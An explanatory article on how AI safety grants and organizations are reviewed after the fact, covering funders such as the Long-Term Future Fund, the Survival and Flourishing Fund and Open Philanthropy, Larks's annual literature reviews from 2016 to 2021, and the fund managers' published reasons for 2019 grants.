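# Public Retrospective Reviews of AI Safety Grants and Organizations

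## What a review of an AI safety grant can observe

AI safety is research, policy work and training meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropists have paid for much of it since the mid-2010s, through grants ranging from a few thousand dollars for one person's project to several million for an institute. Since 2016 a few funders, independent writers and charity evaluators have published their views on why funds made these grants and, less often, on how the grants turned out.

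A judgment is *ex ante* if it is made before the results are known and *ex post* if it is made after they have had time to appear. An ex post judgment of a grant or an organization is a *retrospective*. A grantmaker who writes that a young researcher will probably produce a useful paper is judging ex ante, and someone who reads the paper two years later and finds it useless is judging ex post. Neither has necessarily made a mistake, because a grant that was likely to succeed can still fail.

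### Why these grants are hard to judge

Some charitable work has a result that anyone with the right instrument can measure. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large American funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, describes an example from its work on lead poisoning. A 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the country's food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 percent. Because blood lead levels take time to fall after new rules, the funder often bases grant decisions on earlier measurements, such as how much spice or paint still contains lead. Later blood tests show whether those measurements were a good guide.

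AI safety funders want to lower the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, and a reviewer cannot observe that probability. Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates of single grants less illuminating for goals of this sort (its own example is bioterrorism), and relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens doesn't help much either. Suppose a grant cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, which would be a very large effect for one grant. The chance of no catastrophe would then be 90.1 percent with the grant and 90 percent without it, a ratio of about 1.001. If no catastrophe happened, a reviewer who started at even odds that the grant had worked would finish at 50.03 percent.

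Coefficient Giving points out that a company without profits eventually runs out of money, while philanthropy has no comparable mechanism for moving money to better uses. A foundation can keep funding useless work for as long as its donor is willing. Outsiders have little besides published reviews to help them notice this, and those reviews can trace only part of what a grant leads to.

### One grant, from money to reduced risk

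In a hypothetical case, a fund gives a recent physics graduate $60,000 to spend a year building a test of whether a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

On the day a funder pays a grant, a reviewer can see only the amount, the plan and the applicant's history. The applicant may still change topic or quit.

If things go reasonably well, she produces an *output*, which is something a grantee made, such as a paper, video, course, or tool. Hers is a paper with some code. A reviewer can download both and judge their quality, which takes expertise but no special access.

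An *outcome* is a change that the output caused in the world, such as a method that others adopt or a person who enters the field. Here, an AI company might add her test to the checks it runs before releasing a model. Outcomes are harder to see than outputs, because companies don't publish everything they run and a citation is only weak evidence of use. Adoption isn't automatically good, either, since the company might train its model until it passes the test and learn nothing about how the model behaves elsewhere.

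The reduction in risk comes last. The test might expose a model that would have behaved badly after release, and the company might repair it. A reviewer with full access to the company would see the failed test and the repair, but not whether the repair prevented a disaster.

At each of these steps the reviewer also has to estimate the grant's *counterfactual impact*, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If another group would have built the same test four months later, the grant only brought the test forward by four months, however good the test is. If a second fund would have paid the physicist, her work would have existed either way, and the grant's effect was to leave $60,000 in the second fund's account. A fund that estimates a 60 percent chance of this when it makes the grant should credit itself with 40 percent of the value of her work,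 plus 60 percent of the value of whatever the second fund would do with the money it saved. The paper and the code don't show what would have happened without the grant, so the reviewer has to ask the physicist and the other fund, who can only guess.

Many funders in this field practise *hits-based giving*, accepting many failed grants because they expect a few big successes to make up for them. EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing and counts on "the occasional home run" to make the portfolio worthwhile.

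A run of failures is therefore weak evidence against a funder. If one grant in fifty is a hit, a fund that makes fifty grants has a 36 percent chance (0.98 multiplied by itself fifty times) of having no hits. A fund twice as good at choosing would have a 13 percent chance. So a reviewer who finds no hits among fifty grants has some reason to suspect the worse fund, which is a little under three times as likely to produce that result. Even this assumes that the reviewer would recognize a hit when they saw one.

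### Three funders

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports a movement of people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. EA Funds, which housed it, reports over 820 grants since then, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. The fund specialized in early, small and speculative projects. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders in the field, lists its grants as ranging from $5,000 to $200,000, for individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The fund relied largely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their working hours on research or running organizations, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing team's 2026 post announcing its closure.

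The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for donors to make. It collects applications, asks a changing panel of evaluators to assess them through the S-Process (its procedure for turning several people's stated values into grant amounts), and publishes its recommendations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor. The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that passed on Tallinn's donations.

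*SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives round totals from late 2019 to 2024. With the 2025 round added, they come to about $146 million. That includes $9.62 million from 2023 that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organized, and $9.71 million from 2025 in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The 2026 main round came to another $63.64 million, with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joining Tallinn as a funder. Some of the money goes to other causes, such as longevity research and biosecurity. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a tally that sorts the year's 89 recipients by what their websites describe, puts AI at 86 percent of the 2025 total.

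Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, is by far the largest of the three. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It has helped the couple give away over $4 billion across all causes, and has funded AI safety since 2015. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 through 226 public grants, more than ten times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year. The estimate excludes private grants. Coefficient Giving's staff usually seek out grantees instead of waiting for applications.

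In the early years, those staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts and wrote openly about the possible downsides of new hires. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) concedes that this "didn't scale well". Since the name change, each of its funds has displayed its own featured grants instead of using one shared database.

### The public documents

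Two outsiders, as well as the funders, have written regularly about AI safety funding. Larks, a pseudonymous writer, reviewed alignment organizations (groups that study how to make AI systems do what people intend) every year from 2016 to 2021. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, assesses funds. The funders and these two outsiders have produced five kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | When | What it records |
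|---|---|---|---|
| Payout report | A fund's own managers, chiefly at the Long-Term Future Fund | After a round of grants | Recipients and amounts, usually with the reasons for each grant |
| Recommendation table | The Survival and Flourishing Fund | At the end of a round, often before the money moves | Recipients, amounts, receiving charities and a purpose of a few words |
| Annual output review | An independent writer such as Larks | Around the end of the year | The research that organizations produced that year, with the writer's opinion of it |
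| Grant retrospective | The funder or an outside evaluator | Usually a year or more after the grant | What the grantee did with the money and, where the reviewer can find out, who made use of it |
| Evaluation of a fund | An adviser to donors, such as Giving What We Can | Occasionally | Whether donors have good reason to rely on the fund's choices |

Most of this record, including payout reports and recommendation tables covering hundreds of grants, is based mainly on what funders knew when they chose the grantees. These documents are therefore poor evidence of success, but they record what the funder expected before anyone could adjust those expectations to fit the results.

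The physicist's entry in a payout report would give her name, the $60,000 and perhaps a paragraph on why the fund's managers believed in her. It would cover nothing after the payment, so anything it said about papers or AI companies would be a forecast. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants paid out, worth $12.16 million. The fund had accepted 37.4 percent of applications, or 50 percent excluding those it rejected without a full evaluation. Privacy also limits what can be reported, since 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

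A recommendation table also leaves out the reasons for a grant and what the grantee did with it. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the row for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists a total of $548,000, of which $428,000 is a matching pledge. One group of evaluators accounts for $265,000 of the total and another for $15,000. The purpose is "General support". The row doesn't explain why the two groups differed so much, and readers will not find a later report from the fund on what METR did with the money. The fund tells applicants that in general it "does not track grantee activity after a grant" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), though whoever pays out the money may ask for reports. The main exception is the small, fast Speculation Grants, which are scored in later rounds of the S-Process.

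In an annual output review, the reviewer finally reads the physicist's paper. Larks could judge whether the test was clever and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. A review written within months of publication comes too early for much evidence about whether the work was used, so it mostly covers the output itself. It assesses the year's research ex post, but its readers want to know where to donate next, which it can only assess ex ante.

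Only a grant retrospective has a fair chance of observing the grant's outcome. By then the reviewer can ask an AI company whether it runs a test that the grant funded, and ask the grantee what she would have done without the grant. The reviewer also has to decide what counts as success, and in 2021 an outside evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants set off an argument about this. Even a very thorough retrospective can only establish whether others use the work, and someone still has to estimate how much that use reduces the chance of catastrophe.

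Evaluating a fund means studying the people who chose the physicist, so it does not require following her. Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations about catastrophic risks, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page, which also acknowledges that impact in this area is hard to measure. Such a verdict holds only while the same people are choosing the grants. When the fund closed and EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026, Giving What We Can concluded in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that its earlier evaluation could not carry over to a new team with a somewhat different scope. The closing announcement gave much the same reason for retiring the old name, saying that the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement".

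## Larks's annual reviews of alignment organizations, 2016 to 2021

In late 2016, small donors interested in AI safety could find assessments of individual charities but, as far as Larks knew, no comparisons between them. Open Philanthropy had assessed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how an advanced AI would reason, and had given it $500,000. Larks objected that the assessment did not show whether another group would have used the money better. He was also unhappy about the personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed between its analysts and the people they assessed. He published his own comparison, *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, in December 2016, despite the year in its title.

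Larks has a background in institutional investment and likened reviewing the organizations to a securities analyst's work. He wrote for people who had already chosen AI risk as a cause, and he did not compare it with others. A commenter on the following year's review, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, noted that the first was by then tied for the most upvoted post ever on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site where Larks published. Four more reviews followed, the last in December 2021.

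### How Larks judged a year's work

Each review covered twelve months from the start of December, so that Larks could publish while people were making end-of-year donations. The 2021 review covered work from 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021.

Larks collected the papers that each organization had produced in that window and read as many as he could. In general, he gave most of the credit for a paper with several authors to the first author's organization, and if that author belonged to both a university and a group focused on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), he credited the group.

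Larks judged each paper by how much it added to the understanding of a problem that a very capable AI would pose. He also considered its counterfactual impact, asking whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. He gave no scores. In the 2016 review, he warned readers that the comparison would rest on "a lot of judgement", since nobody can measure the change in risk directly.

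Larks then compared the organization's work that year with its spending to get a sense of its average cost-effectiveness. Finally, he divided its cash and pledged grants by its budget for the coming year to find how many years it could run without raising more money. He used this as a measure of how urgently it needed funding.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that writes mostly about strategy and policy for several kinds of catastrophe, makes a convenient example because Larks could cover nearly all of its AI work. For 2021 he listed six pieces:

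- a primer on collective action problems in AI
- a paper on the ethics of sustainability for AI
- a paper arguing that statements of AI ethics should give some weight to animals
- a paper on AI and environmental ethics
- a survey of existing projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks)
- a statement condemning the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021

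Larks seems to have found GCRI's survey the most useful. He called it "basically a massive list" but knew of nothing else like it since GCRI's 2017 version. It also found, surprisingly, that companies claimed ethical aims more often than academic projects did. He thought the Capitol statement's mention of global genocide was a stretch. He described the other four in a sentence or two each, with little praise. None of the five papers he called excellent that year came from GCRI.

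GCRI spent $415,000 in 2021, or about $69,000 for each listed piece. Larks did not calculate the per-piece figure, and it would be unfair to rely on it, because the same money also paid for an advising programme and work on other risks. GCRI had about $600,000 in cash and pledges and planned to spend $350,000 in 2022, so it had enough for 1.7 years at that rate. Larks was sceptical of charities that sought donations to build reserves of much more than 18 months. By that standard, GCRI did not urgently need more money.

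Larks disliked large reserves because the idle money could fund research elsewhere, and because an organization with years of funding no longer has to convince donors that it is any good. In 2018 he had set his limit at one year of reserves. He argued that if donors always insisted on smaller reserves than a charity wanted, an overcautious charity would keep cutting its activities until it had no budget. He thought this was fine, because the money would go to groups that spent it faster.

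The reserves figure depends heavily on plans for the coming year. The table gives Larks's figures for six organizations in the 2021 review, and the last column divides the same reserves by each organization's 2021 spending.

| Organization | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Cash and pledges | Years at planned spending | Years at 2021 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $240,000 | $650,000 | $340,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
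| AI Safety Camp | $29,665 | $153,400 | $236,000 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| GCRI | $415,000 | $350,000 | $600,000 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Ought | $1.4 million | $2 million | $3.8 million | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| MIRI | about $7.5 million | about $6 million | about $30 million | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| CHAI | $1.25 million | $1.75 million | $11 million | 6.2 | 8.8 |

AI Safety Camp, which brings beginners together to do research, had enough money for eight years at its existing size. It looked moderately urgent only because it planned to grow fivefold, so planning to expand could make an organization look needier. Runway was even less informative for university centres. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford told Larks that the idea wasn't useful there because it had to fund each employee several years in advance. Larks called all these calculations "very naïve" and offered them only as suggestive.

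### 2016 and 2017: a long shot and a bargain

The 2016 review covered 14 organizations, some in a sentence or two. The main contenders were MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. MIRI had spent about $1.75 million that year, and FHI about $1.4 million.

Larks named five papers as the year's most valuable. Two were MIRI's, a third was partly MIRI's, and a fourth was a collaboration between FHI and the AI company DeepMind. One of MIRI's two, *Logical Induction*, dealt with how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. It treated the probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on the statements, and required that no trader be able to exploit those prices very much. The fifth and arguably best paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came mostly from researchers at Google Brain,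 Stanford and Berkeley. None of the reviewed organizations had produced it, so donors had no obvious way to reward it.

When choosing between the two institutes, Larks thought FHI's research was more likely to be useful because it addressed the problem more directly. MIRI's research could prove irrelevant if, as he put it, the answer was "just to add enough layers to your neural net", which is close to how the field has since developed. But he believed that nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped, and that if MIRI was right about the problem, its work mattered more than FHI's.

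Larks published his decision in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that readers could make up their own minds first. He planned to give to both MIRI and FHI, with a lean towards MIRI, and to make a smaller donation to GCRI.

Larks had fewer organizations to choose from in 2017. FHI asked him to leave it out of that year's review, which disappointed him because it had published an impressive list of papers and would have been a strong candidate. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, was doing good work but did not want more money. That left MIRI, GCRI, AI Impacts (a tiny group studying when advanced AI might arrive) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

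MIRI had nothing in 2017 to match *Logical Induction*. Open Philanthropy had just awarded it $3.75 million over three years, largely because one reviewer admired that paper, but Larks refused to credit the same work two years in a row. When he asked MIRI for its main achievements, it pointed him to posts on its research forum, some of which posed and then solved a problem about agents that can stably model one another. Larks thought the posts looked like work in progress and declined to assess them until MIRI wrote them up as papers. He acknowledged that this choice affected his verdict, since MIRI's research was possibly accelerating if the posts counted, but 2017 was "something of a 'down year'" if only papers did.

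Larks described MIRI as a long-shot bet that its particular view of the problem was correct, but thought it was basically irreplaceable if so. GCRI's work was more mainstream, but it had produced a lot on about $117,000, including a survey of every known project to build general AI. MIRI had spent about $1.9 million, sixteen times as much. Larks found GCRI's budget "shockingly low considering their productivity". He made significant donations to both, and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, which had surveyed hundreds of AI researchers on a budget of about $60,000.

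### 2018 to 2020: secret research and wider reading

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific safety reason to release them. Larks's reviews relied on reading papers, and the policy left almost nothing to read from the organization Larks had supported most consistently.

In his 2018 review, Larks wrote of secret research, "I find this very awkward to deal with." He took the case for secrecy seriously. Some safety research might also help people build dangerous systems, and donors who funded only work they could read would be encouraging researchers to publish things that ought to stay private. Researchers might also avoid risky but necessary topics. If saving the world required secret work, someone had to do it, and he could not name anyone much better placed than MIRI.

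But Larks did not think donors could pay people just for claiming to do important things. An organization might publish nothing because it had found nothing worth publishing, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something bad. He considered having donors rely on researchers whose moral character was beyond doubt, but he did not think MIRI's staff met that standard, or that most other organizations' staff would. He also considered having a large donor read the secret work and vouch for it to small donors, and noted that if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not made it public.

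By 2019 Larks also worried that talented, reclusive teams had often spent years on pointless work in the past. The figures in his successive reviews show that MIRI's spending kept rising throughout this period.

| Year | MIRI's spending | GCRI's spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.75 million | $170,000 | 10 |
| 2017 | $1.9 million | $117,000 | 16 |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | $140,000 | 27 |
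| 2019 | $6 million | $250,000 | 24 |
| 2020 | $7.5 million | $300,000 | 25 |
| 2021 | about $7.5 million | $415,000 | 18 |

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programmes it had started in 2017 had been a disappointment and that it was winding them down. Larks wrote in his 2021 review that this did not change his opinion of MIRI much, since he had never given its secret work much credit. His caution looks right in this case, though one case can't show that secret research generally deserves no credit. He still valued MIRI's workshops for computer scientists and its public papers, including a 2019 paper he called excellent, written with colleagues at FHI and OpenAI, on AI systems that develop their own goals during training.

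In 2018 Larks broadened the review, adding several groups and reading more of the literature. He distinguished between research on making current machine learning safer, which would favour donating to CHAI, and direct reasoning about much more capable AI, which would favour MIRI. He said he did not know how to weigh one against the other. In 2019 he began tagging papers by topic so that readers could search by subject as well as by organization. He praised several papers from FHI and CHAI that year and noted that GCRI's output had slowed.

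Larks also stopped expecting much from strategy papers, which discuss how nations, companies or researchers ought to approach AI. He wrote in 2018 that they had helped him in earlier years, but that fewer of them now changed his mind. His 2020 review still covered dozens of them, because FHI and others kept writing them, and his comments were often blunt. He wrote that one paper, which proposed a new way to divide up AI ethics, had a motivating example that supported the division it was meant to replace.

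By 2020 some readers were concluding from the reviews that they should let someone else choose where their money went. One commenter wrote that the review had moved him further towards giving to the Long-Term Future Fund. Larks had a reservation about the fund. He thought donors gave to it to reach small projects they could not find themselves, and that when it passed their money on to a large, well-known organization, they were paying a "mild 'tax'" for a decision they could have made alone.

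### 2021: the funders get a review

The last review was more than twice as long as the 2017 one. It had entries for 23 research organizations, from MIRI and DeepMind to a student and faculty group at Stanford, and for eight funders and support organizations. Larks suggested not reading it from start to finish.

That year, for the first time, Larks asked every organization he contacted which other organization it would most like to see funded, so that he wasn't relying only on his own opinion. The Long-Term Future Fund was by far the most common answer, followed by a vague preference for whatever was short of money. Larks acknowledged that some of the organizations may have hoped for a grant from the fund, but he thought their share of any extra donation would be too small to explain the result. He also cautioned that people tend to name organizations they already know.

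He then estimated how much he agreed with the funders. The Long-Term Future Fund granted roughly $4.96 million in 2021. He classed 66 percent of it as AI-related and thought he would have approved 85 percent himself, counting partial credit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $19.4 million in its two rounds, of which he would have approved 75 percent. These percentages measure how much one informed reader agreed with two sets of grantmakers before the results were known, so they would be the same even if all of them were wrong about which projects would work.

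Larks came closer to a real grant retrospective with Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship, which funds doctoral students, because he compared the results of two classes with what a donor interested in AI safety might have hoped for. He chose the 2018 and 2019 classes, which had had time to produce something, and scanned the abstracts of the publications on the fellows' websites. More than half of the fellows had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and only two had published a paper he considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy had not intended the fellowship only for safety research, and told him that it was partly meant to build a community, but Larks found little evidence that the fellows worked together. Scanning abstracts is a quick check, and some of the students may have moved into safety work later.

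Funders made Larks's job harder by publishing incomplete records. He found that the running total of payouts on the Long-Term Future Fund's website was about eight months old and left out 55 grants worth roughly $3.5 million. He was grateful that the fund's managers had shown him drafts describing their recent activities, but he thought every donor should be able to see them.

### Average output, published papers and one reader

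A new donation funds an organization's future work, which may be very different from its past work. Larks recognized this in his 2016 review, where he planned to start from average cost-effectiveness and then consider what might make marginal cost-effectiveness higher or lower. But he gave no method for the second step beyond checking whether an organization needed money and commenting on its plans.

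When Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI, it had asked to look mainly at papers by recent employees, on the theory that new donations would pay for more people like them. Larks thought this method was a mistake and gave an analogy from investing. A company can buy growth in a small new business to hide a decline in its main one, and a charity might likewise hire productive newcomers while its founders did less and less. Judging only the newcomers would miss the founders' decline.

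It is a good reason to look at the whole organization, but it doesn't make the organization's average results a good guide to what additional donations will achieve. In 2017 MIRI planned to raise its budget to $3.5 million by 2019 to pay for new researchers and a new engineering team. The papers that had impressed Larks were theoretical work by the existing staff. The expansion went largely into the programmes that MIRI later declared a disappointment, and most of the engineers left. Donors who gave after the 2017 review were therefore helping to pay for an expansion that *Logical Induction* provided very little evidence about.

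GCRI presented the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Larks had noticed in 2016 that very small groups lose some of their advantages as they grow, because they can't hire more people who will work for next to nothing, as a founder might. In 2019 GCRI took on a second full-time employee, its spending rose from $140,000 to $250,000, and Larks reported that it produced somewhat less. GCRI told him that several pieces were about to appear and that it was prioritizing quality over quantity. Either explanation may be correct, but a donor relying on the 2017 average would have expected more.

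Larks's focus on papers also favours organizations that write them. He chose it because papers are easier to measure than events or outreach, and because he thought progress would come from persuading AI researchers, who respect good technical work. He thought public outreach on AI policy was probably harmful, because it might make researchers see safety as something that ignorant outsiders were forcing on them. Someone who expected progress to come mainly from regulation would have needed a different review. Larks also found some outreach hard to assess. The Future of Life Institute had persuaded many leading AI researchers to sign an open letter on safety, which he thought might be partly responsible for the subject's new respectability, but he couldn't tell how much credit to give it. In 2016 he chose "to say nothing rather than do a bad job" on the Center for Applied Rationality, which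 ran training workshops.

Larks preferred funding organizations to funding individual researchers, partly because it kept organizations accountable and partly because he feared that donors who backed brilliant people would overfund good talkers and their own friends. The drawback is that an organization's record, like a fund's, can reflect the work of people who have left. By 2021 he had started asking organizations who had joined or left, and found them much more willing to mention arrivals than departures. OpenAI lost most of its safety team around December 2020, so a year later its earlier safety papers were little evidence about the people working there.

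The reviews depended on the judgment of one person, who wrote them in the evenings around a full-time job. Larks was unusually frank about his limits. He wrote in 2016 that he hadn't really followed the mathematics of one MIRI paper, in 2017 that he found another impressive without really understanding it, and in 2021 that he did not understand a key step in a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He also noted that, as a non-expert, he could evaluate papers argued in words much better than technical ones, though he believed the technical ones mattered far more. He sent drafts to the organizations he reviewed, which helps catch factual mistakes, but an organization is a poor judge of whether its own work has been overrated.

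Larks recorded his own predictions inconsistently. In the 2017 review, he wrote that he had expected Arbital, a startup part-owned by MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, to fail, and that it had. A year earlier he had described the startup and worried about MIRI's reputation, but he had not predicted failure. He may well have expected it at the time, but readers can't count an unrecorded prediction when assessing his judgment.

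### What readers disputed

Comments on the reviews partly served as a second review. In 2021 Larks described Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that had earlier studied how to break hard-to-check tasks into pieces that people can check. It was now building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to review literature and suggest research directions. Larks gave little explanation of why a research assistant would make AI safer, and he tagged Ought's only paper that year, on a benchmark, as capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. An Ought co-founder clarified in the comments how Elicit related to alignment. The exchange shows a weakness in judging organizations by their papers, since Ought's case depended on why it was building Elicit, but the benchmark paper was the only research output Larks had to assess.

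Another reader asked why neither the 2020 nor the 2021 review had mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn when none of its hypotheses is exactly right. Larks replied that on reflection the work did seem to be affiliated with MIRI, and that he might review it and edit the post if he had time. His method had no check for such omissions, so a single reviewer could easily miss an entire research programme for two years.

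From 2018 onwards, Larks's reviews included a mild preference for funding projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought the area was expensive and dysfunctional, and suspected that funders who lived there favoured their neighbours. A commenter on the 2021 review asked whether five years of reading the work had changed this view, and how much Larks would expect the quality of alignment research to differ between two new organizations, one in the Bay Area and one elsewhere.

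Larks's data can't show whether a new organization would do better work inside or outside the Bay Area. Comparing the past work of established groups is less useful, because those in the Bay Area differ from the others in age, money and subject. Of the five papers he called excellent in 2021, three came from Bay Area organizations (MIRI, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy) and two from Oxford and Cambridge. Five papers are far too few to compare locations, and the average record of old organizations is no guide to how a new one would do. Larks's preference for funding projects outside the Bay Area could still make sense if Bay Area projects found it easier to raise money, since the best unfunded project would then more often be somewhere else, but his reviews did not measure where an additional donation would do the most good.

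*Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review* opens with admiration for the volume of work Larks covered and his willingness to distill it. In a discussion of his low opinion of strategy research, one participant agreed that most strategy write-ups had not taught him much, while technical ones fairly often had. But he thought this was because useful strategy research was "just ultra difficult", and said some early pieces by Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been very useful. If that is right, a few strategy papers could be worth more than most technical work even though the average is low. Donors who practise hits-based giving would want to know about those few, and Larks's declining interest in the category would have made them easier to miss.

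### The last review

Larks published no review after 2021, and surveys by other people replaced his. The 2021 review showed several signs of strain, including an apology for cutting corners because of his job, other projects, "the miracle of life" and computer games. He had given much the same list of reasons since 2019.

His independence had also become harder to assess. In 2016 and 2017 he had briefly listed his connections, which included a past internship at MIRI, a job application to FHI, and friends at most of the organizations. By 2021 he had many conflicts of interest, some of which another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing. He told readers to assume that he could be conflicted about any organization in the review, and acknowledged that he had once criticized others for being lax about this.

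The donors Larks wrote for also had fewer choices. He concluded that the field's growth in money and researchers made things increasingly hard for individuals. Much of the best research now came from companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, to which nobody could usefully donate, and Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and MIRI were not asking the public for money that year.

Larks appears to have planned another review after the 2021 one. Anthropic, which former members of OpenAI's safety team had founded that year, released its first paper one day after his cut-off, and he wrote that he would cover it in the next review.

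## The Long-Term Future Fund's published reasons for its grants, 2018 to 2020

At first, the Long-Term Future Fund explained very little about its grants. Its only manager, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, gave mostly to established organizations. By July 2018, people in the effective altruism movement were publicly raising concerns about the fund, and a committee took over later that year. In his 2018 review, Larks doubted that this would solve the underlying problem. He reasoned that the fund must already have come across plenty of projects that Open Philanthropy would not back, and would have funded them if it had really been willing to. He allowed that more managers might find more uncontroversial ideas.

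The new managers explained their first round of grants, in November 2018, though sometimes only briefly. They covered Ought in four sentences, calling its approach "interesting and worth trying" and its team strong. They believed Ought needed good hires more than money, so they kept the grant small and intended it partly to show others what kind of organization they wanted to fund. They also funded an AI safety unconference (a meeting whose participants set the programme) in Montreal.

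### How the managers chose in April 2019

The next round was much larger, partly because an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived while it was under way. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted 23 grant recommendations worth $923,150 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had the final say, funded 21 of them, for a total of $875,150 according to the official report, *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Private donors funded the other two.

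Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's five managers, who also ran LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, explained under the Forum post how the managers had chosen from roughly 100 applications. Each manager first scored the applications alone, from −5 to +5, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. They then met by video to discuss every application that at least one of them liked. They also interviewed some applicants, contacted referees and revised their scores. Almost every grant they made had at least two fairly strong supporters and a total score above 3.

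Some managers were unhappy with this method, and Habryka thought it encouraged too much consensus. For example, if one project gets 1 point from each of five managers, and another gets 5 points from one manager, 0 from three and −1 from the last, the first wins by 5 points to 4. The fund would then choose a project that nobody is excited about, which is awkward when it hopes for a few big successes.

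Partway through, the managers tried a new method in which each listed the grants they would make with 15 percent of the budget, and then with 45 percent. Unless another manager vetoed it, a grant on anyone's 15 percent list would mostly go ahead at that person's discretion. The fund would then add grants from the longer lists until the money ran out. With five managers, the short lists alone could take up three quarters of the budget, so one person's enthusiasm counted for much more than before. The managers used the new method, but it changed the result only by adding one grant and dropping another.

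The manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote the case for it, if they had time. Habryka wrote 13 of the 21 cases, Matt Wage four, Alex Zhu three and Helen Toner one. Toner wrote two sentences about a workshop on careers in AI governance, and Habryka wrote more than a thousand words about the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Habryka thought funders in the movement gave too little feedback, so he tried to explain the reasons that had actually persuaded him, including some he found hard to defend in public, and his biggest hesitations.

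### What they wrote about five grantees

Ought received $50,000. Wage repeated the four sentences from November and added one new reason, that Ought got nearly all its money from two sources and wanted more funders. He did not say what Ought had done since the first grant or what results he expected from the second. A later reviewer could count Ought's funders, but that would not help them judge its research.

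Habryka praised MIRI and recommended a $50,000 grant. He took *Logical Induction*, which Larks had admired in 2016, as some evidence that MIRI's methods could make progress. He also argued that its staff had worked on alignment when it brought neither money nor status, which he saw as a strong sign of integrity. He concluded that MIRI would often be right even when it did something strange and he could not see why. This reasoning is very hard to check, because what looks like a failure to outsiders might be a good decision they don't understand. That same winter, Larks had considered MIRI's new secrecy policy and declined to trust the organization that much.

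The grant was small because MIRI already had enough money, though Habryka said he was unsure about that choice. He suspected that a few projects achieve far more than the rest. If what makes a project exceptional, such as its core staff and its choice of problem, stays the same as it grows, then extra money for the best projects should keep doing a lot of good. But he doubted that he could tell which projects were exceptional, and he worried that too much money leads an organization to hire too fast. He was still confused about the value of giving MIRI more and planned to think about it before the next round.

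CFAR got the largest grant, $150,000, and Habryka described his doubts about CFAR in the most detail. He believed that its introductory workshops had done a lot of good by spreading habits of careful reasoning, making participants more effective and drawing people into work on existential risk. But all of its founding staff and many other early employees had left, and he generally expected organizations to get much worse when that happens. The remaining staff seemed less interested in the workshops, and he thought CFAR was struggling to attract talented people.

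Habryka recommended the $150,000 anyway because CFAR might otherwise have had to let many of its staff go. It had skipped its autumn fundraiser after making serious mistakes over a panel it had set up to handle community disputes. The grant would keep it going until the next round, by which time he planned to know more. He also disclosed that CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, which technically made him CFAR's employee.

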